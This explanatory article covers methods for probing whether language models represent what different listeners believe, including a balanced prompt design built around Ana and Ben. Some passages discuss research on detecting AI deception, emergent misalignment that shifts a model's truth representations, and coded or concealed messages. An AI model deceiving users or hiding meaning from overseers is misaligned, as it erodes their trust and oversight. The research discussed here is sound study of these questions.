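# How to test whether a language model represents what its listeners believe

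## What it means for a model to represent what a listener believes

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to write emails and instructions for readers who do not all know the same things, and a message that suits one reader can mislead another. To find out whether a model keeps track of what each reader believes, we can examine both the text it produces and the numbers it computes while producing it. Methods for examining those numbers come from interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks.

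Suppose an organiser asks a model to write to two people, Ana and Ben, about where to meet. The organiser last agreed on the library with Ana and on the café with Ben, and neither knows about the other arrangement. The model sends both of them the message "Come to the place we agreed on." Ana goes to the library and Ben goes to the café. The message doesn't name a place, so they go to different places only because of what each already believed.

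### The terms, applied to Ana and Ben

A listener is anyone who will read or hear the model's message, so Ana and Ben are both listeners. The addressee is the listener the model directs the message to. If the organiser had written to Ana and copied Ben in, both would still be listeners, but only Ana would be the addressee.

A listener belief is what a given listener takes to be true. Ben, for example, believes the meeting is at the café. This belief can be false, and can differ from what the model represents as true. The world state is what is true in the scenario. If the organiser will be waiting at the library, Ana is right and Ben is wrong, but Ben will still go to the café. An audience label identifies the listener by a name, a role such as "new colleague", or whether the listener is a human or an AI. Labels and beliefs are easy to confuse because they tend to go together in ordinary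 text (doctors mostly know what a diagnosis means). But if the organiser had agreed with Ben to meet at the library, Ben's belief would be different and his label would be the same.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a series of processing stages called layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A model with 32 layers that reads a 200-token prompt computes 6,400 hidden states, each typically thousands of numbers long.

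Nobody can read Ben's belief off such a list by eye. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from hidden states, and here the label could be 1 if Ben believes the meeting is at the library and 0 if he believes it is at the café. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

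Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The researcher fits w and b on some prompts and scores the probe on others. A high score means that the hidden state contains information correlated with Ben's belief, but that information may only be about the word "café" in the prompt, which also affects the hidden state.

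### Counting orders of belief

A "second-order belief" here means a belief about someone else's belief or, in a model's case, its representation of what a listener believes. For example, Ben has a belief about a meeting place, and a model's representation of that belief is second-order because it is about his belief.

Developmental psychologists count orders of belief differently. In their standard false-belief task, a child hears about a character who misses a change in the scene, and must predict what the character will do based on the character's outdated belief. Psychologists call the child's attribution of that belief first-order. They reserve "second-order" for one more level of nesting, such as what Ana thinks that Ben thinks. Readers from that field should therefore lower the count used here by one. The organiser's message doesn't require the extra level, because Ana can go to the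 library without having any opinion about Ben.

When applied to a language model, "belief" is also shorthand. It means a representation, whether or not the model believes anything in the way Ben does.

### How people design messages for listeners

The organiser's sentence depends on a common practice that Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, called audience design. Speakers fit each utterance to particular listeners and what those listeners believe at that moment, and listeners rely on them to do so. In Clark and Murphy's example, Anne mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre. Pierre may have met several men yesterday, but the only meeting that he and Anne both know about is the one with Jacques. He reasons that Anne would not have used the phrase unless she expected it to be enough for him, so he takes her to mean Jacques.

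Anne and Pierre's common ground is what they share in this way. It can come from belonging to the same community, from a shared experience, or from an earlier conversation in which somebody stated the fact. The phrase "the place we agreed on" relies on an earlier conversation. The organiser has had a different conversation with each listener, and so has a different common ground with each.

Clark and Murphy also describe an experiment in which a researcher stopped students on the Stanford campus and handed them a photograph of President Ronald Reagan beside his budget director, David Stockman. People in a separate survey had assumed that everyone knew Reagan and that Stockman was much less familiar. When asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", students answered that it was Reagan. When asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", they answered with Stockman, and only two of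 20 thought the researcher meant Reagan. The photograph and the words "this man" were the same in both cases, so the students worked out the referent from what the questioner seemed to assume they knew.

Speakers do not design what they say for everyone who hears it. Herbert Clark's summary of his own research, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, distinguishes the participants in a conversation from bystanders, to whom speakers have no duty to be clear and from whom they may want to hide what they mean. Clark and Ed Schaefer studied this hiding in *Concealing One's Meaning from Overhearers* (1987) and found that overhearers could often identify what pairs of speakers were talking about even when the speakers tried to obscure it.

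In social psychology, the multiple audience problem is that of conveying one thing to one audience and something else, or nothing, to another at the same time. Fleming and Darley (1991), in *Mixed Messages*, had people record videotapes that gave the location of a secret meeting. Some recordings were truthful, some were misleading, and others carried a hidden message for one audience underneath a believable false one for another. The senders conveyed the hidden messages with hand signals and teenage slang. The tapes were then shown to the other senders, the senders' friends and parents, and adult strangers. The intended audiences understood the hidden messages, and the rest did not notice them. Van Boven et al. (2000), in *When social worlds collide*, likewise found that people could pass a secret word to one audience while concealing it from another, though they overestimated how well they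 did it.

A dogwhistle is a familiar case of one text with two readings. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) describes dogwhistles as coded expressions that convey one meaning to a broad audience and a second, often hateful or provocative, meaning to a narrow in-group. Its example is "cosmopolitan", which many people hear as "worldly" and a few hear as "Jewish". The in-group recognizes what sort of person is speaking and combines that with the literal content to infer the coded meaning. If anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have intended only the literal meaning.

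Slang and dogwhistles depend on a code that only some groups know. Knowing a listener's group is usually enough to predict how they will interpret the words, so these cases are closer to audience labels than to listener beliefs in the narrow sense. Ana and Ben, however, differ over a single fact and may belong to all the same groups, so predicting what Ben will do requires knowing about one particular conversation.

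### Whether speakers consult the listener's beliefs

Psychologists have disputed the seemingly obvious claim that a speaker whose words suit a listener must have consulted some picture of that listener. Clark and Marshall, in *Reference Diaries*, treat the matter as a question about memory, asking what record people keep of the facts they share with others and how they consult it when they refer to something. Clark and Murphy answer that speakers keep a kind of personal diary of events in which they and other people took part. On this account, the organiser looks up the last conversation with Ben, finds the café there, and judges that Ben will understand the phrase.

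The rival position is that speakers plan what to say mostly from their own point of view and consider the listener's only as an afterthought. Their words would often suit the listener anyway, because people who talk to each other tend to know much the same things. Keysar (1998) argued in *Language Users as Problem Solvers* that the traditional account of how people settle on one meaning among several has theoretical and empirical problems. Some of the evidence for the rival position comes from speakers' slips. In the experiment reported in *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, speakers described an object that both parties could see, such as a triangle, while only the speaker could see a larger triangle. Calling the shared triangle "small" makes sense only to someone who can see both, and speakers sometimes leak private information in this way.

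In conversation, a speaker can also get a meaning across without a good picture of the listener, because the two can fix misunderstandings as they talk. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe reference as joint work, in which the speaker chooses words based on the partners' common ground so far and both then make sure that the listener has understood. A message sent only once, like the organiser's, can't be corrected this way. If it suits Ben, either the writer took account of his belief beforehand or it suits him by some kind of luck.

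The idea of consulting a listener has an exact form. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, work within the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of mathematical models in which a speaker chooses words by reasoning about how a listener would take them. The simplest listener in the framework hears an utterance u and spreads probability evenly over the objects o that u fits. The speaker then picks an utterance with probability proportional to e raised to its utility, where

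U(u, o) = β₁ ln P(o | u) − β₂ c(u)

P(o | u) is the probability the listener gives the intended object, c(u) is the cost of the utterance, and the two β values weight these two terms. Suppose the scene contains a big blue object, a big red one and a small blue one, and the speaker means the small blue one. "Small" fits only that object, so the listener gives it probability 1. "Blue" fits two objects, so the listener gives it probability 1/2. With β₁ at 1 and no costs, the speaker says "small" two times out of three.

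This basic version has one listener, but it extends to Ana and Ben if each has a separate P. Continuing the constructed example, suppose the organiser wants Ana at the library and Ben at the café but can send only one message. "Come to the library" gives Ben's café a probability of 0, so its utility for Ben is minus infinity. "Come to the place we agreed on" gives probability 1 to the right place for each of them. The two P terms contain the second-order beliefs, and without them the formula would not favour the vaguer sentence.

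But the formula only predicts which words a speaker chooses. A speaker who had learned that "the place we agreed on" works well in situations like this would choose the same words without computing anything about Ben. Degen and colleagues test their model against people's choices in online reference games, and those choices alone are not enough to distinguish this speaker from one who does compute something about Ben.

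### Why the model's text does not settle the question

A language model has learned from a lot of text that people wrote for audiences, so it could plausibly have picked up the phrases without representing what listeners believe. A researcher might ask it for one message to Ana and another to Ben and compare them. If the messages differ, the model has responded to some difference between the prompts, which may be the listener's belief, the name, or just the word "café" a few lines above the request. In this example, both messages are "Come to the place we agreed on". The model could have written that because it tracked both beliefs and found a phrase to fit both, or because it reused a stock phrase from other invitations.

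Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) describe the same doubt in research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states. Language models answer many questions about what characters in stories believe. Critics have compared them to Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him.

A model's answers also depend heavily on the prompt. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early large language model, for the covert meanings of dogwhistles. It gave the right meaning in 8.5% of responses when the prompt contained neither a definition of a dogwhistle nor the word "secretly", and in 54.3% when the prompt contained both. Anyone who had tried only the first kind of prompt would have concluded that GPT-3 had learned very little about dogwhistles.

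Wrong answers can mislead in the same way, as Zhu and colleagues found. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The story ends with a statement about the pitcher, and the statement is labeled both for whether it is true and for whether Noor believes it.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains... | True in fact | True according to Noor |
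|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

Noor's view matches the facts in half of the four cases, so knowing the facts doesn't help to predict it. Zhu and colleagues ran similar stories through Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, and trained linear probes on its attention heads, the components within a layer that carry information from one token to another. Probes on many heads could recover what was actually true. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

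When the researchers asked the model what the character believed and gave it two answers to choose from, it was right 95% of the time if the character had seen the change, but only 33% of the time, worse than chance, if the character had not. The probes and the questions used different stories, so their results are not strictly comparable. Still, a researcher who saw only the answers would have had little reason to suspect that anything in the model distinguished the character's belief from the facts.

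Noor, however, is a character in a third-person story and doesn't read what the model writes. A model might track her beliefs well enough to answer questions about her, yet not use that ability when it writes a message to someone like Ben. No published study appears to run the whole experiment on a model that writes for two listeners with different beliefs. That experiment would include the prompts, the probes, and a test of whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

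In such an experiment, a representation of Ben's belief would be something in the hidden states that changes when his belief changes, but not when only the world state, his name or Ana's belief changes. The prompts would have to include the crossed version of the example, in which Ana expects the café and Ben the library, since otherwise a probe could score perfectly by telling the two names apart. The model would also have to use the representation when it writes. A probe cannot establish this, because a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the message. To test it, a researcher has to alter the hidden state to match a Ben who expects the library, and see whether the model writes to him differently.

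## What could be mistaken for a listener belief

A hidden state can change whenever Ben's belief changes and still not represent that belief. Philosophers have met the same difficulty in deciding when a hidden state counts as one of the model's own beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more reasonable it is to treat it as a belief. The criteria were written for beliefs about the world, such as that Paris is in France, so each must be adjusted somewhat to fit a model's representation of what Ben believes.

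### Four criteria, restated for Ben

A probe for a model's own beliefs is accurate if it gives mostly correct answers to questions whose answers the model should have learned. For Ben, the correct answer is whatever Ben believes, so the probe should output "café" even if the organiser is waiting at the library. The prompt's writer decides what Ben believes, so this probe is easier to score than one for the model's own beliefs about string theory. But a high score can mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined a probe for truth that scored above 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had learned something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

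Coherence requires consistent results across rewordings and across logically related sentences. If a probe finds that Ben expects the café, it should also find that he doesn't expect the library, and it should find the same whether the prompt says that he "thinks the meeting is at the café" or "has the café in his diary". If Ana and Ben disagree, a model that represents a different place for each of them is correct, though it would be incoherent if it took the meeting itself to be in both places. This criterion may be hard to meet. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) examined how 12 language models represent their own and others' beliefs, and found structured representations that were brittle when the prompt changed.

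Uniformity means that the same method of reading the hidden states works across subjects. A probe trained on meeting places should also recover what Ben believes about a deadline or a price, and it should work for other listeners. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track Ben's beliefs in a different way for each subject, but a researcher would then not know where to look for them.

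A model uses a representation if that representation influences what the model writes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model recommends an umbrella to somebody going out in the rain. A researcher then shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends a newspaper instead, which is evidence that it was using that state. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is generally hard to test, because a model's output also depends on its goal, and true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as an honest one. The organiser's prompt reduces this difficulty by stating the goal. If the model is supposed to get Ben to the library, changing its representation of where he expects to go should change the message predictably.

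Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria on models' own beliefs by training linear probes on hidden states and on single attention heads. Large models met the accuracy criterion by distinguishing true statements from false ones well. They also met the use criterion, since pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did next. Coherence was moderate, as measured with calibrated probes and by applying probes across datasets. Probes trained on diverse data found a direction for truth that stayed consistent across domains. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have beliefs.

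These results concern whether a statement is true, and a model could meet all four criteria for representing that without representing anything about Ben. But since uniformity came with diverse training data, a probe for Ben's belief trained only on libraries and cafés might fail on deadlines because of its narrow training, even if the model represents both kinds of belief in the same way.

### Who the listener is

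Herrmann and Levinstein list properties that a probe could track instead of truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being something most Westerners believe. A probe for Ben's belief could also track the wrong property, because at least six things besides belief can make the hidden states differ between Ana and Ben. The simplest is the audience label. Crossed prompts reveal a probe that has learned only the names, because it still predicts "café" when Ben expects the library.

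A label can also bring a lot of other information with it. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that compresses what a model infers about a user into one short vector. A second copy of the model has to reproduce those inferences from the vector without seeing the conversation. The method covers 13 attributes, including continent, gender, education, interaction style and trust in AI, and uses about 27,000 real conversations. A model that writes to "Ben, a first-year student" may therefore have a fairly detailed representation of him that includes nothing about this meeting.

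Style is harder to separate, because it can depend on the belief. Suppose the organiser is at the library. Ana knows this, so a message to her needs only one line, but Ben has the wrong place and may need an apology and an explanation. The hidden states could differ because the model is about to write a longer, more careful message. Swapping Ana's and Ben's beliefs doesn't fix this, because the apology moves to Ana. The researcher has to ask for the same tone and length in every message, and include cases in which both listeners are wrong, one expecting the café and the other the park, because a probe that detects only the need for an apology can't distinguish those two beliefs.

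### The words the model is about to write

Hidden states also contain information about text that the model has not yet produced. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. These networks could predict how long the answer would be, which of four animals would appear in a story, and which of five options the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. Across the eight models tested, the predictions of length were much better for those with instruction training. Some of this success may come from information about the prompt rather than a plan for the answer. For example, a harder maths problem needs more steps, so a network that detected difficulty would also predict the number of steps.

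A probe for Ben's belief may instead detect a word the model is planning to write. If the model is about to write "See you at the café", the hidden state may already contain "café". The model chose that word because of what Ben believes, so the planned word and the belief match in every prompt.

The message "Come to the place we agreed on" separates Ben's belief from the words the model plans to write, because the words are the same whatever Ben believes. If a probe can still tell whether Ben expects the café or the library, it can't be relying on the words of the message. It could still be picking up a word that the model considered and didn't choose. To check this, the researcher can ask for a message that has to mention the other place, such as a reminder to Ben, who now expects the library, to bring back a mug from the café. A probe that detects planned words should output "café" here,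 while one that detects Ben's belief should output "library".

### The world state and the wording of events

If the organiser is waiting at the library, a probe for the world state would output "library" for both listeners, which matches Ana's belief by coincidence and doesn't match Ben's. The organiser's location therefore has to vary independently of both beliefs. Many of the attention heads that Zhu and colleagues probed reflected the facts but not the character's view, so a researcher who picked a head for its high score on prompts where everyone is right could easily pick one that carries no information about Ben's belief.

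*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses prompts in which a character believes that a red cup is blue, and the model answers questions about the belief and about the cup's real colour. Steele and colleagues searched for a small part of the hidden state that changes the answer when copied in from another prompt. The part that controlled the answer about the belief also controlled the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of its full effect in three models. The model seems to store "blue" in a general-purpose place for colours, with nothing there to mark it as somebody's belief. A separate part, at the end of the question, selects whether the model answers with the belief or the fact. When they removed the component for belief from one model, OLMo-2-7B, its correct answers about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

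A probe that finds "café" in a hidden state may therefore be detecting only that the model is storing a café. The information that links the café to Ben could be at another token, and may not appear until the model uses it.

The prompt also has to explain how Ben came to expect the café, and a probe can learn to recognise that explanation. If "did not see the new message" always appears when Ben expects the café, the probe can give the right answer from that phrase alone. Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell whether a colour word was in a clause about belief or one about reality, and it was right every time in layers 1 to 28. But the part of the hidden state that controlled the model's answer did not distinguish between the two. Perfect accuracy from the first layer onwards suggests that the probe was detecting nearby words such as "believes".

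The remedy is to include prompts that share most of their wording but imply different beliefs. "Ben did not see the message that moved the meeting to the café" contains almost the same words, but leaves him expecting the library. Every prompt should also mention both places. In a check by Steele and colleagues, a small model that could not track what one character thinks another believes scored 94% when the story mentioned only one colour, which it could copy, but 28% when the story mentioned two.

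Some prompts should state Ben's belief outright, and others should leave the model to infer it from what he saw. Steele and colleagues used both kinds. When they changed which of two painters the character had watched in the second kind, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. A component they found with one kind of prompt also worked on the other, with 74% to 97% of its full effect in models without instruction training. A probe for a listener belief should also transfer between the two kinds.

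Wording can also affect what the model itself accepts. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models on facts introduced by different expressions of belief. Some expressions led the models to accept the facts more consistently than others did, and larger and instruction-trained models were less likely to agree with the context.

### The model's own belief

A model that writes to someone with a false view might adopt that view while it writes. It would represent the meeting as at the café while writing to Ben, and as at the library while writing to Ana. A probe for what the model represents as true would then match each listener's belief, even though the model had represented neither listener.

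The nearest evidence comes from role-play, which is a stronger demand of the same kind. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters, of whom ten were historical figures and five were general types from a period. For each character, they wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They then scored each statement with a linear probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements about other matters, using a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

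The researchers induced the characters in several ways. The lightest methods were a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and a set of biographical questions and answers. They also trained the models further on 300 answers in character, and used a more thorough procedure called Open Character Training, which first trains the model to favor the character's answers over its own and then trains it on descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad material, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

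Besides using the probe, the researchers tested Llama's behaviour in two ways. In one test, they presented the false claim as the model's own statement and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
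| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model's rise of 0.28 was measured on different falsehoods, which deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. The lighter methods changed what the models said but had little effect on what they represented as true. With only the system prompt, Llama identified itself as the character every time. A model trained on 300 answers often withdrew a claim when challenged but kept speaking as the character.

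This suggests that a model could write to Ben without coming to believe him. But the lighter methods did have a small, selective effect. Under the system prompt, the character's own falsehoods kept higher truth scores than the matched ones for all 15 characters. A probe needs only a consistent difference, so it could recover Ben's belief from a shift in the model's own belief, even one far too small to count as a change of mind. The statements were also about science and history, which are well covered in a model's training data. The model's only information about this meeting comes from the prompt, so its belief about the place may change more easily.

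Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give some support to that second worry in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and included prompts announcing "opposite day" so that the probe would not simply track which answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed conversations, not written by Gemma, in which a chatbot claims to be conscious or describes itself as a god. The model's representation of basic science facts hardly changed, but for questions on the topic of the conversation it reversed, and the probe scored the factual answers as non-factual. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. When the conversation was an argument between two chatbots, the representation switched back and forth as the speakers took turns.

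A model could adopt Ana's view while writing to her and then Ben's while writing to him, so finding a different belief in each case isn't enough to rule this out. The researcher has to look for both beliefs at the same token. If probes recover "library" as the meeting place for Ana and "café" for Ben from one hidden state, a single adopted view can't account for both. It also helps to measure the model's own view in the same prompts, with a probe for truth and a direct question about where the organiser will be.

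### Whether there is a belief to find

Measuring the model's own view assumes that it has one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is often unclear whether a prompt has changed a model's beliefs, started a role-play or led it to say something it believes is false. In one test, a system prompt told Gemini, a Google model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They normally found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and interpreted this as a real change in its beliefs about itself. The effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". In other scenarios, including one that cast Gemini as a secret service agent, it almost always returned to its usual identity when told to stop role-playing.

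Smith and colleagues attribute the difficulty to limited evidence. Observers can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they have a good idea of what it wants. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and its beliefs shift with the context much more than an animal's do. In plain conversation it also only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, no other action shows which statement it believed.

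They nonetheless think that people can attribute beliefs to models, on practical grounds. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they say a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. Their example of a hard case is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have a view of what its owner will think, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. We can test this by seeing whether it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. We can test a model that writes to Ben in the same way. If we suppose that the model thinks Ben expects the café, we should be able to predict its directions, its reminders and its answers to his questions, even when the prompt is reworded.

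This reply makes the experiment easier to interpret, because Ben's belief doesn't depend on what the model sincerely thinks. Even if the model treats the whole prompt as fiction, it could represent Ben's belief equally well, since a novelist also has to remember what each character believes. Doubts about role-play mostly affect the comparison between Ben's belief and the model's own view.

However, the practical reply can't establish what the hidden states contain. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without any part of it representing that attack, because each move comes from a general search. Similarly, we might predict a model's messages to Ben very well by assuming it knows what he expects, and still find nothing in its hidden states that we could decode with a probe as his belief.

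## Writing prompts in which only the listener's belief changes

A probe's score means little unless the prompts separate Ben's belief from everything that usually varies with it. In the constructed example, four things can vary: the place Ana expects, the place Ben expects, the place where the meeting will actually be, and which of the two listeners the model writes to. Each has two possible values, so there are 16 combinations, or cells. If the researcher writes the same number of prompts for each cell, knowing any three of the values doesn't help predict the fourth.

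### The sixteen cells

In the following prompt, Ana expects the library, Ben expects the café, the meeting will be at the library, and the model writes to Ben:

> The meeting will be at the library or the café. The organiser agreed with Ana on the library, not the café. The organiser agreed with Ben on the café, not the library. The organiser has now booked the library, not the café, and has told neither Ana nor Ben. Write to Ben for the organiser. Send either "Come to the place we agreed on" or "The place has changed; call me."

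The right choice is "The place has changed; call me", because the other message would send Ben to the café. To change only Ben's belief, the researcher swaps "café" and "library" in the third sentence. Ben now expects the library, so the right choice becomes "Come to the place we agreed on". The same swap in the second sentence changes Ana's belief, and in the fourth it changes the actual place.

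Each row of the table below is one combination of the two beliefs and the actual place. The last two columns give the right message for each addressee, and each entry in those columns is one of the 16 cells. "Agreed" means "Come to the place we agreed on" and "changed" means "The place has changed; call me."

| Ana expects | Ben expects | Meeting is at | Message to Ana | Message to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
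| library | library | library | agreed | agreed |
| library | library | café | changed | changed |
| library | café | library | agreed | changed |
| library | café | café | changed | agreed |
| café | library | library | changed | agreed |
| café | library | café | agreed | changed |
| café | café | library | changed | changed |
| café | café | café | agreed | agreed |

Every prompt names each place four times. The eight prompts to Ben therefore contain exactly the same words, and a program that only counted words couldn't tell them apart. A program that looked in the right sentence could still find Ben's belief, so the probe has to beat a baseline that uses only the text.

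### Balancing order and wording

The closest published precedent for these prompts is the written false-belief task in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The task has 12 short stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while Sean watches or while he is out of the room. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to "box" and "basket".

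Besides what Sean knew, they varied which location the story mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence stated his belief ("thinks") or implied it ("goes to get the book from"). They also mentioned each location twice. The plot gives little reason to mention the basket before Anna uses it, so they had Sean pick up a sweater from it early on.

These precautions mattered because GPT-3 was more likely to choose the book's original location when the story had mentioned that location first, regardless of what Sean knew. Which location the story mentioned last had no clear effect. In the organiser's prompt, the place Ben expects always comes first in his sentence ("on the café, not the library"), so half of the prompts should use "not on the library but on the café" instead.

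The order of the two people needs the same treatment. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believed a container held. They found that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and uses these marks to look up the answer. In one experiment, they took part of the model's hidden state from another story, which introduced the characters in the opposite order and used different drinks, and copied it into the model's run on the original story. The answer was coffee in the original story and tea in the other, but the model answered "beer", the other drink in the original story, because the copied state held a position and the model looked up the drink at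 that position.

If Ana always comes first, a probe for Ben's belief might therefore be detecting "the place that goes with the second person", and it would fail when Ben came first. Half of the prompts should introduce Ben before Ana, and the opening sentence should name the café first as often as the library. The three changes of order turn the 16 cells into 16 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 prompts. Trott and colleagues had 12 stories, and the same number of pairs of names and places would give 1,536 prompts. Each name must appear equally often with each belief and in each position.

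The verb can also hint at whether a belief is false. GPT-3 leaned towards a false belief when the final sentence said "thinks", and towards the true location when it said "goes to get". Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same 192 passages to 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found the bias in those models and in people. The bias is reasonable, since people seldom say that somebody "thinks" something they regard as plainly true. "Ben thinks the meeting is at the café" therefore hints that the meeting is somewhere else. The prompt above avoids belief verbs and reports only what Ben agreed to. Versions that use "thinks" or "expects" should use the same verb for both listeners in every cell, so that the verb doesn't vary with the belief.

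### Why the model may send only two messages

Hidden states can contain a word before the model writes it, as Dong and colleagues found for the animals in stories. This effect can be strong when the prompt constrains the ending. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete rhyming couplets and trained linear probes to predict the final word from the hidden state at the end of the first line, on average eight tokens earlier. Probes did far better on couplets than on ordinary text, where predictions eight tokens ahead were no more accurate than guesses based on word frequencies. When the researchers replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of completions. The other models they tested hardly changed, even where the probes worked well, and kept using the rhyme word itself.

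The organiser's situation limits what the message can say, much as a poem's first line limits the rhyme that follows, so a probe could well find a place name the model is planning to write, too. Restricting the model to the two messages prevents this.

Let x be +1 if Ben expects the library and −1 if he expects the café, and let y be +1 if the meeting is actually at the library and −1 if it is at the café. "Come to the place we agreed on" is right when x and y are equal, that is, when x × y = +1. "The place has changed; call me" is right when x × y = −1. Whichever place Ben expects, the meeting is there half of the time, so each message is right half of the time. A probe that detected only which message the model was about to send would therefore predict Ben's belief no better than chance.

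Together, however, the message and the actual place reveal what Ben believes. If the meeting is at the library and the model is about to write that the place has changed, Ben must expect the café. To combine the two values, a probe has to multiply them, and a linear probe can only add them. Suppose a hidden state contained only the message and the actual place, as two separate numbers. A linear probe trained on balanced cells would give both numbers a weight of zero. A more flexible probe could learn the multiplication and score perfectly even though nothing in the hidden state represented what Ben expects, which is a reason to start with linear probes.

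The argument assumes that the model chooses the correct message. If the model sent "Come to the place we agreed on" whenever Ben expected the library, regardless of where the meeting was, the message would again be a clue to Ben's belief. The researcher therefore has to check that the messages the model actually sends are balanced across Ben's beliefs.

Letting the model name the place would break the design in one of several ways, depending on how it writes:

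- It might always name the actual place, as in "Come to the library." This message is right for every listener, so the model has no need to consider what Ben expects.
- It might name the place when Ben is right ("See you at the café") and ask him to call when he is wrong. The place word then matches his belief in half of the cells and is absent from the other half. A probe that detected only the planned place word, and guessed when there was none, would score 75%.
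- It might also name the place when correcting him, as in "We're not meeting at the café after all." The first place word in the message is now the one Ben expects in every cell, so the same probe would score 100%.

With the two fixed messages, its score would be 50%. The messages still differ in tone and length, but those differences are also balanced across the beliefs. Replacing both messages with nonsense codewords would further check for effects of their wording.

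### Three tasks for the same listeners

In the prompts above, the model writes for one listener at a time. The researcher could also give the model a message to read, or ask it to write a single message for both listeners.

When the model only reads, every prompt ends with the same message, "Come to the place we agreed on", and the researcher compares the hidden states at those words. Because the message is fixed and the model doesn't choose it, any difference that tracks Ben's belief must come from the earlier text. This makes the reading task the cleanest test for a representation of his belief, but it can't show whether the model uses that belief when it writes.

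Asking a model to write for a particular listener tests whether the listener's belief affects the model's choice of message. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) describes an earlier system that adapted its messages to the listener. A speaker had to describe one of six images so that a listener could pick it out. Each listener had learned about only one kind of scene, such as food or vehicles. Listeners chose the right image 83% of the time for scenes they knew and 19% for others, where guessing would give 17%. Before speaking, the system predicted which image the listener would choose after hearing the planned description. If it predicted a wrong choice, it adjusted the speaker's hidden state and produced a new description. For example, it could describe a picture of food to a listener who knew only indoor scenes by mentioning the bookshelves in the picture.

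That study compared the adapted speaker with one that assumed its listener knew everything the speaker knew. The same comparison can be made for the organiser. A writer who assumes that Ben already knows where the meeting is will always send "Come to the place we agreed on", and will be right in exactly half of the cells. A model has to do better than that before its messages are evidence that it represents what Ben believes. In the 2023 study, though, the speaker was told which type of listener it faced, so it adapted to an audience label rather than to a listener's belief.

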